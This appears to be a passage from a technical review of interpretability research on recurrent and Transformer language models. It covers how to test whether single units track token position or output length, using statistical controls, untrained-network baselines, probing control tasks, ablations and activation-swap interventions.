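Agreement between stages of a single run is weaker evidence, because the checkpoints share their starting weights and a unit's best match may be the same unit at an earlier stage. Bau and colleagues compared the final English–Spanish model with its own earlier checkpoints, and 8 of the top 10 units and 34 of the top 50 were the same as in the comparison with other models. Two random selections of 50 from 500 units would share about five. The result is mostly of practical value, since a researcher with one training run can get a similar list. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*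 (2025) followed units through training in five Transformers to see when matches between separately trained models appear and whether they last.

Some single-model rankings are poor substitutes for the cross-model ranking. Dalvi and colleagues ranked units by variance and by distance from the mean, and fewer than 10% of the top 50 matched the top 50 of the cross-model ranking. With 2,000 units, chance alone would give 2.5%. Both Dalvi and colleagues and Bau and colleagues also found that erasing top-ranked units in running models damaged the translations, which is separate evidence from the correlations.

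High agreement also doesn't show that the unit is the right level of description. If position strongly affected the whole state, almost any mixture of units would follow it and have good matches in other networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, introduced a baseline to check for this. For each unit in one of five separately trained Transformers, they found its best correlation with a unit in each of the other four. From this they subtracted its best correlation with random mixtures of the units in a layer, then averaged the difference over the four models. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 units exceeded the random mixtures by more than 0.5. They take this as further evidence that individual units are the wrong level of analysis for most of what a network does.

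Position units were among those that recurred, mostly in the first three layers. But these models receive each token's position as part of their input, so their position units do not have to count. An LSTM receives no such input, and the random-mixture baseline would be at least as informative for an LSTM. Bau and colleagues did not include that baseline, but they found that unit 464 depends on position slightly more than the best SVCCA direction does, which is some evidence that single units matter.

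Finally, two units can correlate almost perfectly and still track different quantities. For example, a unit in one network might count words, while a unit in another counts the total characters in those words. If word lengths vary independently around an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 3, the two units correlate at 0.96 over sentences of 30 words. Both would rank near the top in a cross-model comparison, and grouping by position would explain most of the variance in each. Testing on a mix of sentences with only very short words and sentences with only long words would distinguish the two units.

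## Statistical controls: when a high correlation says little

Position always increases within a sentence, so it correlates with anything else that mostly rises or mostly falls, such as the number of characters or nouns so far, or a memory cell whose value slowly grows. A high R² between a unit's activation and the number of tokens read is therefore weak evidence that the unit counts tokens.

### A unit that fills up

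If a leaky cell has a forget gate of 0.9 and receives the same input at every token, its value approaches ten times that input in smaller and smaller steps.

| Tokens in every test sentence | R² with position | Last step as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 39% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.003% |

The weights are the same in every row, yet a researcher would report a nearly perfect counter from ten-token sentences and a mediocre one from hundred-token sentences. R² can also rise with text length, as it does for a unit whose error in tokens stays fixed, so there is no general correction for length.

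Almost any cell can drift like this, because its average input is rarely exactly zero.

### A unit that counts something else

Suppose a cell keeps everything it has stored and adds a varying amount at each word, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of earlier words. Over many sentences of $n$ words, its R² with position is

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{6\sigma^2}{\mu^2 (n-1)}}$$

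A cell that adds 1 at every content word and nothing at words like "the" or "of" has $\sigma = \mu$ if half the words are content words. Its R² is 0.83 in 30-word sentences and 0.94 in 100-word sentences. The best unit that Shi and colleagues found in a translation model had an R² of 0.894. In 30-word sentences, a cell that counted a random 64% of the words would have the same R².

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checks whether the scores researchers use to match neurons to labels drop when the labels get worse, for instance after someone adds wrong labels at random. R² does badly on this kind of check. It is symmetric, so a perfect word counter still scores 0.83 against a target that skips a random half of the words.

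### Choosing the best of a thousand units

The highest score in a large scan is usually partly due to chance. In a single 20-token sentence, one in a thousand units of noise reaches an R² of 0.46, so a scan of a thousand such units would probably find a "position unit" with about that score. This effect almost disappears over thousands of sentences. Choosing the unit on one set of sentences and reporting its score on another keeps the selection from inflating the reported score.

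Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how the possible error grows with the number of candidates. They study one neuron and many candidate labels in vision models, but the same argument covers one quantity and many candidate units. Let the score be an accuracy, such as how often a unit correctly indicates whether a word is in the first or second half of its sentence. With $K$ candidates and $N$ independent observations, there is a 95% chance that every estimated accuracy is within

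$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2N}}$$

of the true one. For 10,000 observations, the margin is 1.4 percentage points with one candidate and 2.3 with a thousand. For 100 observations, it is 14 and 23 points. The number of independent observations matters much more than the number of units.

Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They draw 100 resampled sets of images, label the neuron again on each, and add labels in order of frequency until the chosen labels cover at least 95 of the 100 results. Someone scanning for position could resample sentences in the same way and count how often the same unit ranks first. If unit 109 ranked first in only 40 of 100 scans, it would be one of several roughly equal candidates.

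A neuron's top rank is not evidence in itself, because some neuron always ranks first. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for neurons tied to single diagnostic codes of emergency patients in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. One of its two scores depends on a neuron's rank, so the top neuron of $N$ gets a p-value of $1/N$. With $C$ codes and two scores, the correction for multiple tests multiplies that by $2NC$, giving $2C$, which is at least 2 and so can never be significant. Only the second score can therefore be significant. This score, selectivity, is the share of a neuron's total association that goes to one code. By that measure, the best neuron-code pair was significant in two of four tasks.

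Their test also assumes that a neuron's scores for different concepts are independent, which they list as a limitation. This limitation would be serious for length, because consumed length, generated length and relative position rise together.

### Tokens of one sentence are not independent

Neighbouring tokens have nearly the same state, so a sentence of 20 tokens contains far less evidence than 20 separate observations. If a unit moves up or down at random after each token, with no preferred direction, its R² with position within one sentence averages about 0.44, almost regardless of the sentence's length. In a standard test that assumes 20 independent observations, any R² above 0.20 is significant at the 5% level.

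In the next sentence, the same unit's activation will drift differently, so its R² over many sentences falls to nearly zero. A plot of one sentence is therefore weak evidence, and the number of sentences matters more than the number of tokens.

Resampling whole sentences accounts for the dependence between tokens in the same sentence. The researcher draws as many sentences as the test set contains, with replacement, keeps each sentence's tokens together, and computes R² again. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the R² values form a 95% confidence interval. If the sentences come from a small number of documents, resampling whole documents is safer.

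The significance tests in recent papers on neuron explanations often compare one explanation method with another. *SAEExplainer* (2026) resamples features of a language model 10,000 times to test whether its explanations score higher than a rival method's, and *LINE* (2026) compares methods for vision models with a Wilcoxon test paired by neuron. These tests can show that one method is better on average, but not whether the label on a particular neuron is right.

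### Long sentences and full stops

Late positions occur only in long sentences. Suppose half of the test sentences have 10 tokens and half have 30, and a unit is 1 throughout the long ones and 0 throughout the short ones. Such a unit might respond to legal language, which tends to come in long sentences. Its R² with position is 0.24, although it never changes within a sentence. Scoring sentences of one length at a time removes this effect.

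Matching sentence lengths makes a different problem worse, because the final full stop is then always at the same position. Position explains 100% of the variance of a unit that marks only that full stop, just as it did for the unit that marked only the first word. The scan should leave out the final punctuation mark.

If the researcher can measure a rival quantity $z$, partial correlation removes its straight-line contribution. For a unit $x$ and position $t$, it is

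$$\rho_{xt \cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xt} - \rho_{xz}\,\rho_{tz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{tz}^2)}}$$

Suppose a noisy character counter correlates at 0.95 with the number of characters. If the numbers of characters and words correlate at 0.96, the counter also correlates at 0.91 with the number of words, an R² of 0.83. Controlling for characters reduces the counter's correlation with words to zero, while controlling for words leaves a correlation of 0.65 with characters, so the unit follows characters. Partial correlation can only account for alternative variables that have been measured, and it fails when two quantities are exact linear functions of each other, because the formula then gives 0/0.

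Changing the text is more thorough. Shuffling the words of a sentence breaks up its phrases and moves the full stop. Replacing the words with random ones removes every clue except the count. Liu and colleagues did this by testing on equally long sequences of rare words. A unit that fails on random words is hard to interpret because it may still count well on the ordinary text the network learned from. Passing does not rule out drift, since the leaky cell with constant input passes every shuffle. The counter of content words also passes, unless the test includes some sentences with many content words and some with few.

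### Curved relations

The leaky cell's value keeps rising with position, so its rank correlation with position, which compares only the order of the values, is exactly 1 at every length in the table. Position also explains 100% of the variance. The R² of the linear fit falls from 0.98 to 0.72 only because the rise is curved. Rank correlation would still miss a unit that rises and then falls.

Neither measure shows how finely a unit can distinguish positions in practice. If the first token adds 1 to the leaky cell, the thirtieth adds only 0.047. If the words add noise of 0.05, neighbouring positions beyond that point are nearly impossible to tell apart. Unlike the summary scores, a plot of the typical error at each position would show where the unit stops being useful.

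### Untrained networks

An untrained LSTM can contain cells whose values rise with position and then level off. Programmers commonly initialize the forget-gate bias to 1, which sets the gate to about 0.73. With that gate and a constant input, a linear fit between a cell's value and position has an R² of 0.87 over 10 tokens and 0.51 over 30. Real words add noise, which lowers a single cell's R², but the best of a thousand untrained cells could still resemble a position unit on short sentences. A regression on all thousand could do even better by combining curves that level off at different speeds.

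*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. (In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that predicted the emotional scenes.) The researcher builds $B$ copies of the network with random weights, runs the same analysis on each, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

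When a trained network is compared with 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. A position scan should pick the best unit in each random network, just as it does in the trained one, and compare the trained network's best unit with those. This also accounts for the chance that the best of a thousand units correlates highly with position by luck.

Some familiar results fail the test. In BERT, a Transformer language model, classifiers on every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly re-initialised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In Pythia-160m, another Transformer, a regression from the word vectors alone predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45, and the R² was still 0.38 after the vectors passed through random layers. The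 trained network's final layers did perform better than their random counterparts.

A unit may correlate with position more strongly than units in an untrained network do and still not be counting. Training often moves forget gates close to 1, as Karpathy and colleagues saw, and a cell that leaks less will drift for longer, whatever it stores. That drift can itself correlate with position. A stricter comparison would be a network of the same size trained on the same text, but for a task in which length is useless.

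### Control tasks

A flexible classifier can learn a task from almost any input that identifies the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of classifier, or probe, to predict it. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

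"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model built from bidirectional LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently than accuracy did. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4.

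*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. Position isn't a property of the word, so it needs a different version. One option is to give each position a random number that stays the same in every sentence, so that every first word might get 17 and every second word 4. A linear fit from a single unit to these numbers has an expected R² of only $1/(n-1)$, or 0.03 for 30 positions, so this control adds little to a single-unit scan. A regression on a thousand units might fit them well. Its high R² on the real positions would then show that the state distinguishes positions, but not that anything in it rises steadily with position.

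*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task in which "love" is always a noun or always a verb does not resemble language, and that pure memorisation solves it best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on the control, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's state cannot contain the random labels. This objection also applies to scrambled positions, because if the state has a distinct pattern for every position, a high control score reflects the network as well as the regression.

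### Rankings that come from a probe

Dalvi and colleagues ranked units for position by their classifier weights. A common way to check such a ranking is to retrain the classifier on the top units alone and see whether it still does well. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, show that this check does not separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the classifier.

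"On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models" separates the quality of a neuron ranking from the quality of the classifier by testing each ranking with two different classifiers. It compares three ranking methods, one of them a slightly modified version of Dalvi and colleagues' method, along with the reverse of each ranking and a random order. The data covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual Transformers. In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier did better with random or even deliberately bad neurons than the other did with its own top neurons.

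A high score for the top ten units means little without the score of ten random units under the same method. Shi and colleagues don't report this comparison for their ten best first-layer units. If position affects much of the layer, ten random units might score almost as high.

The second pitfall is to assume that the network uses whatever a probe can find. Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons for Spanish gender without a probe, by how much each neuron's average value differs between the genders. When they moved the values of the top 50 neurons in an early layer towards the average for the other gender, the model predicted the right word in the wrong gender in 37% of cases. This ranking usually did worse than others when they scored rankings by classification, but it was the best at finding neurons that the main model used. The equivalent for position would sort units by the difference between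 their average values at early and late words.

### Reporting a position unit

A paper that claims to have found a position unit could reasonably include the following:

1. State the quantity, the vector ($c$ or $h$), the unit of measurement, and exactly which tokens the score covers.
2. Choose the unit on one set of sentences and score it on another.
3. Give a confidence interval from resampling whole sentences, and say how often the same unit wins when the scan runs again.
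4. Score several sentence lengths separately, without the final punctuation mark.
5. Report R², rank correlation and variance explained by position side by side, with a plot of the unit's value against position.
6. Score the obvious rivals, such as characters, content words and distance since the last punctuation mark, and give partial correlations.
7. Repeat the test on shuffled sentences and random words.
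8. Run the whole scan on at least 19 untrained networks and compare the winners. For sets of units, add random sets of the same size.
9. Repeat the scan on a second trained network.

The table shows which of these steps the main published studies took. "No" means that the paper does not report the step.

| Step | Shi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Bau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data for choosing and scoring units | No | Scored on a test set; choice of units not described | Did not choose units by position |
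| Resampling of whole sentences | No | No | No |
| Equal sentence lengths | No | Yes | No |
| Shuffled or random words | No | Yes | No |
| Rival quantities | No | No | Token identity |
| Measure that allows for curves | No | No | Yes |
| Untrained networks | No | No | No |
| Several trained networks | No | No | 18 |

Liu and colleagues also don't state which timesteps their single-unit scores cover (see step 1). None of the three studies compared its units with those of an untrained network, so we don't know how close an untrained LSTM would come, on the same sentences, to the R² values of 0.894 and 0.919 or to the 92% of variance that position explains in Bau and colleagues' top unit.

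## Erasing and setting units to test whether the model uses them

To find out whether a network uses a unit that tracks position, a researcher has to change the unit's value in a running model and watch the output. If the unit controls length, the output should get longer or shorter by a predictable amount. Most published interventions on recurrent translation models are less specific, in that they set whole groups of units to zero and measure how much worse the translations get.

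### Erasing the top-ranked units

Bau and colleagues ran the encoder of an English–Spanish model on each sentence as usual, then set chosen units to zero in the hidden states of all the source words before decoding. They chose the units from rankings of how well other trained networks match each unit. Erasing the top 50 of 500 units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3.

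Dalvi and colleagues found an even larger contrast in their bidirectional models. Erasing the top 50 units, 2.5% of the total, lowered performance by 15 to 20 points, compared with 0.5 points for the bottom 50. Erasing units in order of variance or distance from the mean did less damage, so the harm does not come simply from silencing the units whose values vary most.

Both studies show that the decoder relies on the units that recur across training runs. Many of those units track position, which suggests but does not prove that the decoder relies on position.

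### Why the damage does not isolate position

The erased sets also contain units that track words. Position explains over half the variance in eight of Bau and colleagues' top ten units in the MinCorr ranking, but in only three of the top ten in each of the regression and MaxCorr rankings. If losing position were the main cause of the damage, erasing the top 50 MinCorr units should have done more damage than erasing the top 50 from the other two rankings, but the damage was similar for all three. In the SVCCA ranking, nine of the top ten directions mostly depend on the current word, and erasing only five directions lowered the score by 15 points.

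BLEU is also the wrong outcome for a claim about length. It is defined as

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the human translation, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the human translation. Suppose a model drops from 40 points to 24. It could be choosing equally good words but stopping at 66% of the right length, or it could be writing translations of the right length with worse words. Neither study reports how long the translations were after the erasure.

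The erasures are also in the encoder. Bau and colleagues' decoder uses attention, so position units in the encoder can help it find the next source word to translate. Without them, it might skip a phrase or translate one twice. But the decoder can still count its output in its own state, so the translation's length might not change much even if every position unit in the encoder were erased.

Dalvi and colleagues came closer to a targeted test when they erased units in the order their classifiers ranked them for parts of speech and for semantic labels. This did less damage than erasing the top cross-model units and more than erasing the bottom ones. They also trained a classifier for position but do not report erasing its top units. A better experiment would erase only the position units, compare the result with erasing the same number of random units, and report output length.

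### Zero is also a position

Setting a position unit to zero does not remove its information about position. Dalvi and colleagues' unit 1903 is near zero in the middle of a sentence, so setting it to zero gives every word the value of a word in the middle. In Shi and colleagues' 2016 copying network, unit1 returns to zero when the output is complete. Setting it to zero in the decoder should therefore make the network stop early, rather than just deprive it of information about length. Replacing the unit's value with its value at a randomly chosen position would remove the information without favouring one part of the sentence.

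Erasing a single unit can also underestimate how much the model uses it. If a dozen other units carry the same information, the decoder may do almost as well without it. The effect may also be small at each position but accumulate over many. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a Transformer neuron that helps make the model repeat itself. Zeroing it at one position changed the probability of the repeated word by less than 0.0001, and its influence became visible only over the hundreds of tokens of a full response. A test of a length unit should likewise run until the decoder reaches the end of the sentence.

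### Steering tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues also set units to chosen values instead of zero. They looked for encoder units that predict a property of the translated word, such as its tense. They then changed those units at the source word, ran the decoder, and checked whether the aligned word in the translation had the desired property.

| Change | Units set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
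| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Many of the failed attempts to change tense partly worked. When Bau and colleagues tried to turn the present into the past, 42% of the words ended up aligned to no tensed word, and only 8% stayed in the present. At the best setting for tense, BLEU fell by about 2 points. Changing more than five units did not help with number or gender, which they take as a sign that these properties are spread more widely.

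These experiments are much better evidence of use than the erasures, because they test for a particular predicted change in the output. But some of the values are extreme. In the printed examples, the tense unit is set to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, although an LSTM's hidden state can only take values between −1 and 1. The decoder clearly responds to changes this large, but it is less certain that the unit determines the tense within its normal range.

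The paper reports no such test for position, even though units 464 and 342 top its rankings and depend on position more than on any other property measured. Testing position would need a different procedure from testing tense. Tense belongs to one word, so a unit can be set to one value at that word. A position unit has a different value at every word, so the natural change is to shift all its values by the same number of places.

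### Length control through the initial cell state

Kikuchi and colleagues made the cell state control length by design. Instead of the encoder's final cell state, the decoder of their headline writer starts with

$$m_0 = b \times length$$

where $b$ is a learned vector with one entry for each of the 200 units and $length$ is the desired length in bytes. Information about the article still reaches the decoder through its initial hidden state and through attention. They trained the model on about 3.6 million pairs of an article's first sentence and its headline, giving it the true headline length each time.

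The output lengths clustered around the requested length, and quality did not suffer. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with human summaries, on 500 news documents. All the methods had to stay within the length limit.

| How the model gets the length | 30 bytes | 50 bytes | 75 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't; the output is cut off | 14.34 | 20.00 | 25.87 |
| Remaining length as an input at every step | 14.23 | 20.78 | 26.73 |
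| Length in the initial cell state | 14.31 | 20.87 | 25.87 |

Changing the number in $m_0$ while keeping the article the same makes the headline longer or shorter. This is causal evidence that an LSTM can regulate its output length through its cell state. But the model was trained to respond to that number, so the result does not show that an ordinary decoder regulates length the same way.

Requesting a different length does not single out a unit either, since it changes the whole cell state. To test one unit, one could start from the cell state for 50 bytes, set a single coordinate to its value for 75 bytes, and measure how much longer the headline gets. Kikuchi and colleagues do not report trying this.

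The LSTM formula limits what that one coordinate could do. To count down exactly, unit $j$ would have to move by $|b_j|$ for every byte in each word. A cell with an open forget gate can add or subtract at most 1 per token, so if the longest words have 15 bytes, $|b_j|$ cannot exceed 1/15. For a request of 75 bytes, the unit would then start at most 5 from zero. Since tanh is nearly flat beyond 2, the hidden state would barely change with the count until about 30 bytes remained.

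### Why empty translations score so well

If counting units keep the model from producing EOS until the translation is long enough, an empty translation should be extremely improbable. Shi and colleagues started from this expectation in their 2020 paper on empty outputs. They describe the earlier finding as a single unit that counts source words and then target words. This fits unit1 in the 2016 copying network better than it fits the full-scale translation model, where several units contributed to the decision to stop.

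The 2020 experiments used Transformers and a very wide beam search, which kept 512 candidate translations at each step. For about half of 200 German test sentences, the highest-scoring English translation was empty. The share of empty translations was about the same from English to German, but it was 1% to 3% between Chinese and Japanese.

Part of the explanation is that a translation's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Each token lowers the total, and an empty translation has only one token, an immediate EOS. The German–English model gave this EOS a log probability of −8.94 and each token of the human translation −0.40 on average. By those averages, a human translation of more than about 22 tokens scores lower than the empty one.

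Label smoothing, a common training technique that reserves a little probability for wrong tokens, makes this worse. With it, the average per token fell to −0.51 while the immediate EOS was −9.41, which lowers the break-even point to about 18 tokens.

The other cause lies in how the network produces EOS. Its probability at step $t$ is proportional to

$$\exp(h_t \cdot e_{EOS})$$

where $h_t$ is the model's state and $e_{EOS}$ is a learned vector that stays the same at every position. When translations of similar sentences vary a lot in length, the model has to give EOS some probability at many positions, and some of it leaks to positions where no training sentence ever ended. Shi and colleagues tested this by removing English–German training pairs with unusual length combinations. As the lengths became more predictable, the share of empty translations fell from 42.5% to 20% and then to 1%.

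They also trained models with a separate end token for every sentence length. In the German–English model, the log probability of ending immediately dropped to −30.7, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They did not apply label smoothing to the new end tokens, but this cannot explain the drop, because the model with a single end token and no smoothing was still at −8.94. The model apparently had enough information to rule out an empty translation but did not use it well with a single end-token vector.

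A log probability of −9.41 is about 1 in 12,000, so the model does make EOS unlikely at the start, and an ordinary decoder, which keeps only a few candidates, will rarely choose it. But this only makes EOS unlikely compared with the next word, and the effect is too weak to make short translations unlikely compared with complete ones. A counting unit could have exactly this limited effect.

The experiments cannot show whether unit 109 has it, because they used Transformers, which have no LSTM cell state. But Shi and colleagues note that the problem lessened somewhat when the field moved from LSTMs to Transformers, so whatever counting the LSTMs did gave no better protection against it.

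### Shifting one unit by $k$ tokens

A more decisive test would move one unit to the value it would normally have $k$ tokens later, without changing anything else. If the unit holds the count that the decoder uses, the decoder should stop $k$ tokens early. For an LSTM, the test could work as follows:

1. Choose the unit on one set of sentences and measure $s$, its average change per generated token.
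2. Translate new sentences normally and record where EOS comes.
3. Translate them again, but add $k \times s$ to the unit's cell state at one step. For a unit like 109, which rises as the decoder writes, a positive $k$ should bring EOS forward and a negative $k$ should delay it.
4. Repeat for several values of $k$ and plot the change in output length against $k$.
5. Do the same with other units, shifting each by an equal number of its own standard deviations.

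The shift has to be in $c$, because the LSTM computes $h$ from $c$ at every step. Changing only $h$ would affect the next word and the next gates but leave the stored count unchanged. The size of the shift keeps the unit at values it normally takes, unlike setting a tense unit to −50. The shift can still create combinations that never occur in practice, such as one unit indicating five remaining tokens while another indicates eight.

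The content also has to stay the same. This is easy to check in the copying network, where a shift of two should produce the same string without its last two letters. A translation that lost its last two words would no longer be a sentence, so the decoder may choose different wording. To separate this change in wording from the change in stopping point, one can feed the decoder its original translation word by word and compare the probability of EOS at each step with and without the shift. A shift of $k$ should move the whole EOS curve by $k$ tokens. The probability of a full stop should move with it, since most sentences end in one.

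A partial effect would also be informative. Suppose the decoder stops when a weighted sum of units, $\sum_i a_i c_i$, reaches a threshold, and unit $i$ changes by $s_i$ per token. The sum then rises by $\sum_i a_i s_i$ per token, and shifting unit $j$ by $k$ tokens' worth adds $k a_j s_j$. So EOS should come earlier by

$$k \cdot \frac{a_j s_j}{\sum_i a_i s_i}$$

tokens. The fraction is the unit's share of the count. A slope of 1 in step 4 means that the decoder depends on this unit alone, while a slope of 0.1 means that it is one of about ten equal contributors.

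With a share of 0.1, a shift of three tokens would move EOS by 0.3 tokens, which usually wouldn't change the output. The probability of EOS is a more sensitive measure. In the example that Shi and colleagues plotted in 2016, it rose from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ just before the end. If that rise took place over one token, a shift of 0.1 tokens would multiply the probability by about 2.5.

If the forget gate is 0.9, only 35% of a shift remains after ten tokens. This decay can hide a real effect, so the experiment should also include shifts close to the end.

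Testing the procedure on a network with a known counter would show whether it works. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes such a network, built by hand with a single hidden unit. Each `a` adds a fixed amount $v$ to the cell state, each `b` subtracts $v$, and the network outputs "true" if the total is at least $v$. Adding $3v$ to the cell state must have the same effect as three extra `a`s.

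### The closest experiments so far

Nobody appears to have published this test for a single unit in a recurrent network trained on ordinary text. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, where they shift a whole group of units. They trained a GRU encoder–decoder on consecutive lines of books and song lyrics. Each input ended with a word and a number, and the model had to put that word at that position in its output. It succeeded about 98% of the time.

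Lee and colleagues then looked for units that indicate how many steps remain before the assigned word. About 20% of the units did so for each word. Their values jumped when the encoder read the number, with larger jumps for later positions, and then moved steadily back. When the researchers replaced only these units' values with those from $k$ steps earlier, the assigned word came $k$ steps late in about 99% of cases, for $k$ from 1 to 3.

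This result matches the prediction, and the values used were ones the network had produced a few steps earlier. The model still placed the word correctly 98% of the time when its previous output words were replaced with random ones, so the count hardly depended on the text. But the test covers only the position of one assigned word, at positions up to 13, and does not measure when the sentence ends. By the formula above, the group's share of the count is close to 1, but the share of any one member is unknown. Lee and colleagues remark that the individual units do not seem to correlate strongly with the count, so a regression scan might have missed them.

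Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to read a number of items and then write the same number of response tokens before EOS. In an LSTM with 20 units, the activations of neurons 12 and 18 visibly tracked the number of response tokens left to write. Grant and colleagues copied both activations from one sequence into another to test whether the network would then use the first sequence's count. It wrote the right number of tokens in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors showed no consistent pattern, such as stopping one token early.

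They present this as a warning against interpreting correlations without interventions. It is a good one, though the test may have been harder on the two neurons than it looks. The paper describes the swap as one in the hidden state vector. If that means $h$ alone, the matching coordinates of $c$ kept the old count, and even a perfect counter would have reverted to it at the next step. Repeating the swap with both vectors would settle this. (Grant and colleagues had much more success when they changed directions that mix many units.)

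*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports a test on Transformers with the right outcome measure, the probability of a known final word. The prompts ask for a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word. Copying a layer's activations from a prompt with one target length into a prompt with another made the final word much more likely at the position where the copied length called for it. The test copies whole vectors, so it does not isolate a single unit either. A fixed final word would suit a recurrent decoder well, because the researcher could measure that word's probability instead of judging whether a shorter translation still has the same content.

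## Controlled experiments in which the count is spread over many units

In the 20-unit LSTM of Grant and colleagues, two neurons had plots that resembled the count. Swapping their values between runs transferred the count in only 39.9% of trials. Copying the state's value along one direction, which can mix all the units, transferred it in 82.6%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the direction covered both the hidden state $h$ and the cell state $c$, while the neuron swap may have covered only $h$. Still, the network had a count that could be moved between runs, and most of it lay outside those two neurons.

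### Swapping part of the state after a change of axes

Suppose two units each hold a mixture of a count $n$ and some unrelated quantity $m$:

$$h_1 = \frac{n + m}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{n - m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the standard deviation of $m$ is three times that of $n$, each unit's R² with the count is only 0.1. But $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals $n$ exactly, so rotating the axes by 45° makes one coordinate the count and the other $m$.

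Copying $h_1$ from a run with a count of 8 into a run with a count of 3 would change the count to 5.5 plus half the difference between the two runs' values of $m$, rather than to 8. The errors would therefore vary from trial to trial, which could explain why Grant and colleagues saw no consistent pattern in the errors after their neuron swap.

Their main method, distributed alignment search, learns the right axes from data. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it for networks in which a quantity seems absent when researchers look unit by unit but appears after a change of axes. The method multiplies the state by a learned matrix $Q$ and assumes that some of the new coordinates hold the count. It then takes those coordinates from a source run, keeps the rest from a target run, and converts the result back:

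$$h^{new} = Q^{-1}\bigl((1 - D)\,Q h^{target} + D\,Q h^{source}\bigr)$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. If the target run has three responses left to write and the source run has seven, the network should write seven more after the swap. Training adjusts $Q$ to produce this behavior while the network's own weights stay fixed. Grant and colleagues used 10,000 swaps for training and measured success on new swaps. A trial succeeded only if every remaining response and the EOS were correct.

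### Which count did the networks keep?

The networks received 1 to 20 items and a trigger token, then output one response per item and an EOS token. Grant and colleagues left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training and analysed only networks that were more than 99% accurate. In one version of the task there were three kinds of item, in another all the items were alike, and in a third the items and responses were the same token.

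A program could solve this task with a single count that rises with each item, falls with each response, and triggers EOS at zero. Once the responses begin, this count is the remaining length. A program could also keep two counts, the consumed length (items read) and the generated length (responses written), and stop when they match. The table shows how often a swap had the effect expected under each program.

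| Network | Type of map | Quantity swapped | Three kinds of item | One kind of item | Same token for items and responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Orthogonal | Single count | 94.6% | 90.8% | 37.0% |
| GRU | Orthogonal | Items read | 48.1% | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| GRU | Linear | Single count | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GRU | Linear | Items read | 91.7% | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| LSTM | Orthogonal | Single count | 99.3% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
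| LSTM | Orthogonal | Items read | 54.2% | 40.9% | 86.0% |
| LSTM | Linear | Single count | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| LSTM | Linear | Items read | 98.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

An orthogonal map only turns the axes, so the count has to lie at right angles to everything else in the state. Under this restriction, the single count clearly did better in the first two versions of the task. (Some swaps of "items read" succeed anyway, because the two programs agree until the first response.)

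The GRUs that used one token for both purposes are the main exception, at 37.0%. Grant and colleagues plotted the state of one of them along its two directions of greatest variance. The state moved along a line while the network read items. At the trigger, it jumped back to the start of a parallel line and moved in the same direction, at a speed that depended on the number of items. The activation of a unit aligned with these lines would rise during the responses at a rate that differed between sequences, somewhat like that of a unit that tracks relative position. Grant and colleagues wrote a program to imitate this behaviour, but it also matched poorly, at 58.1%.

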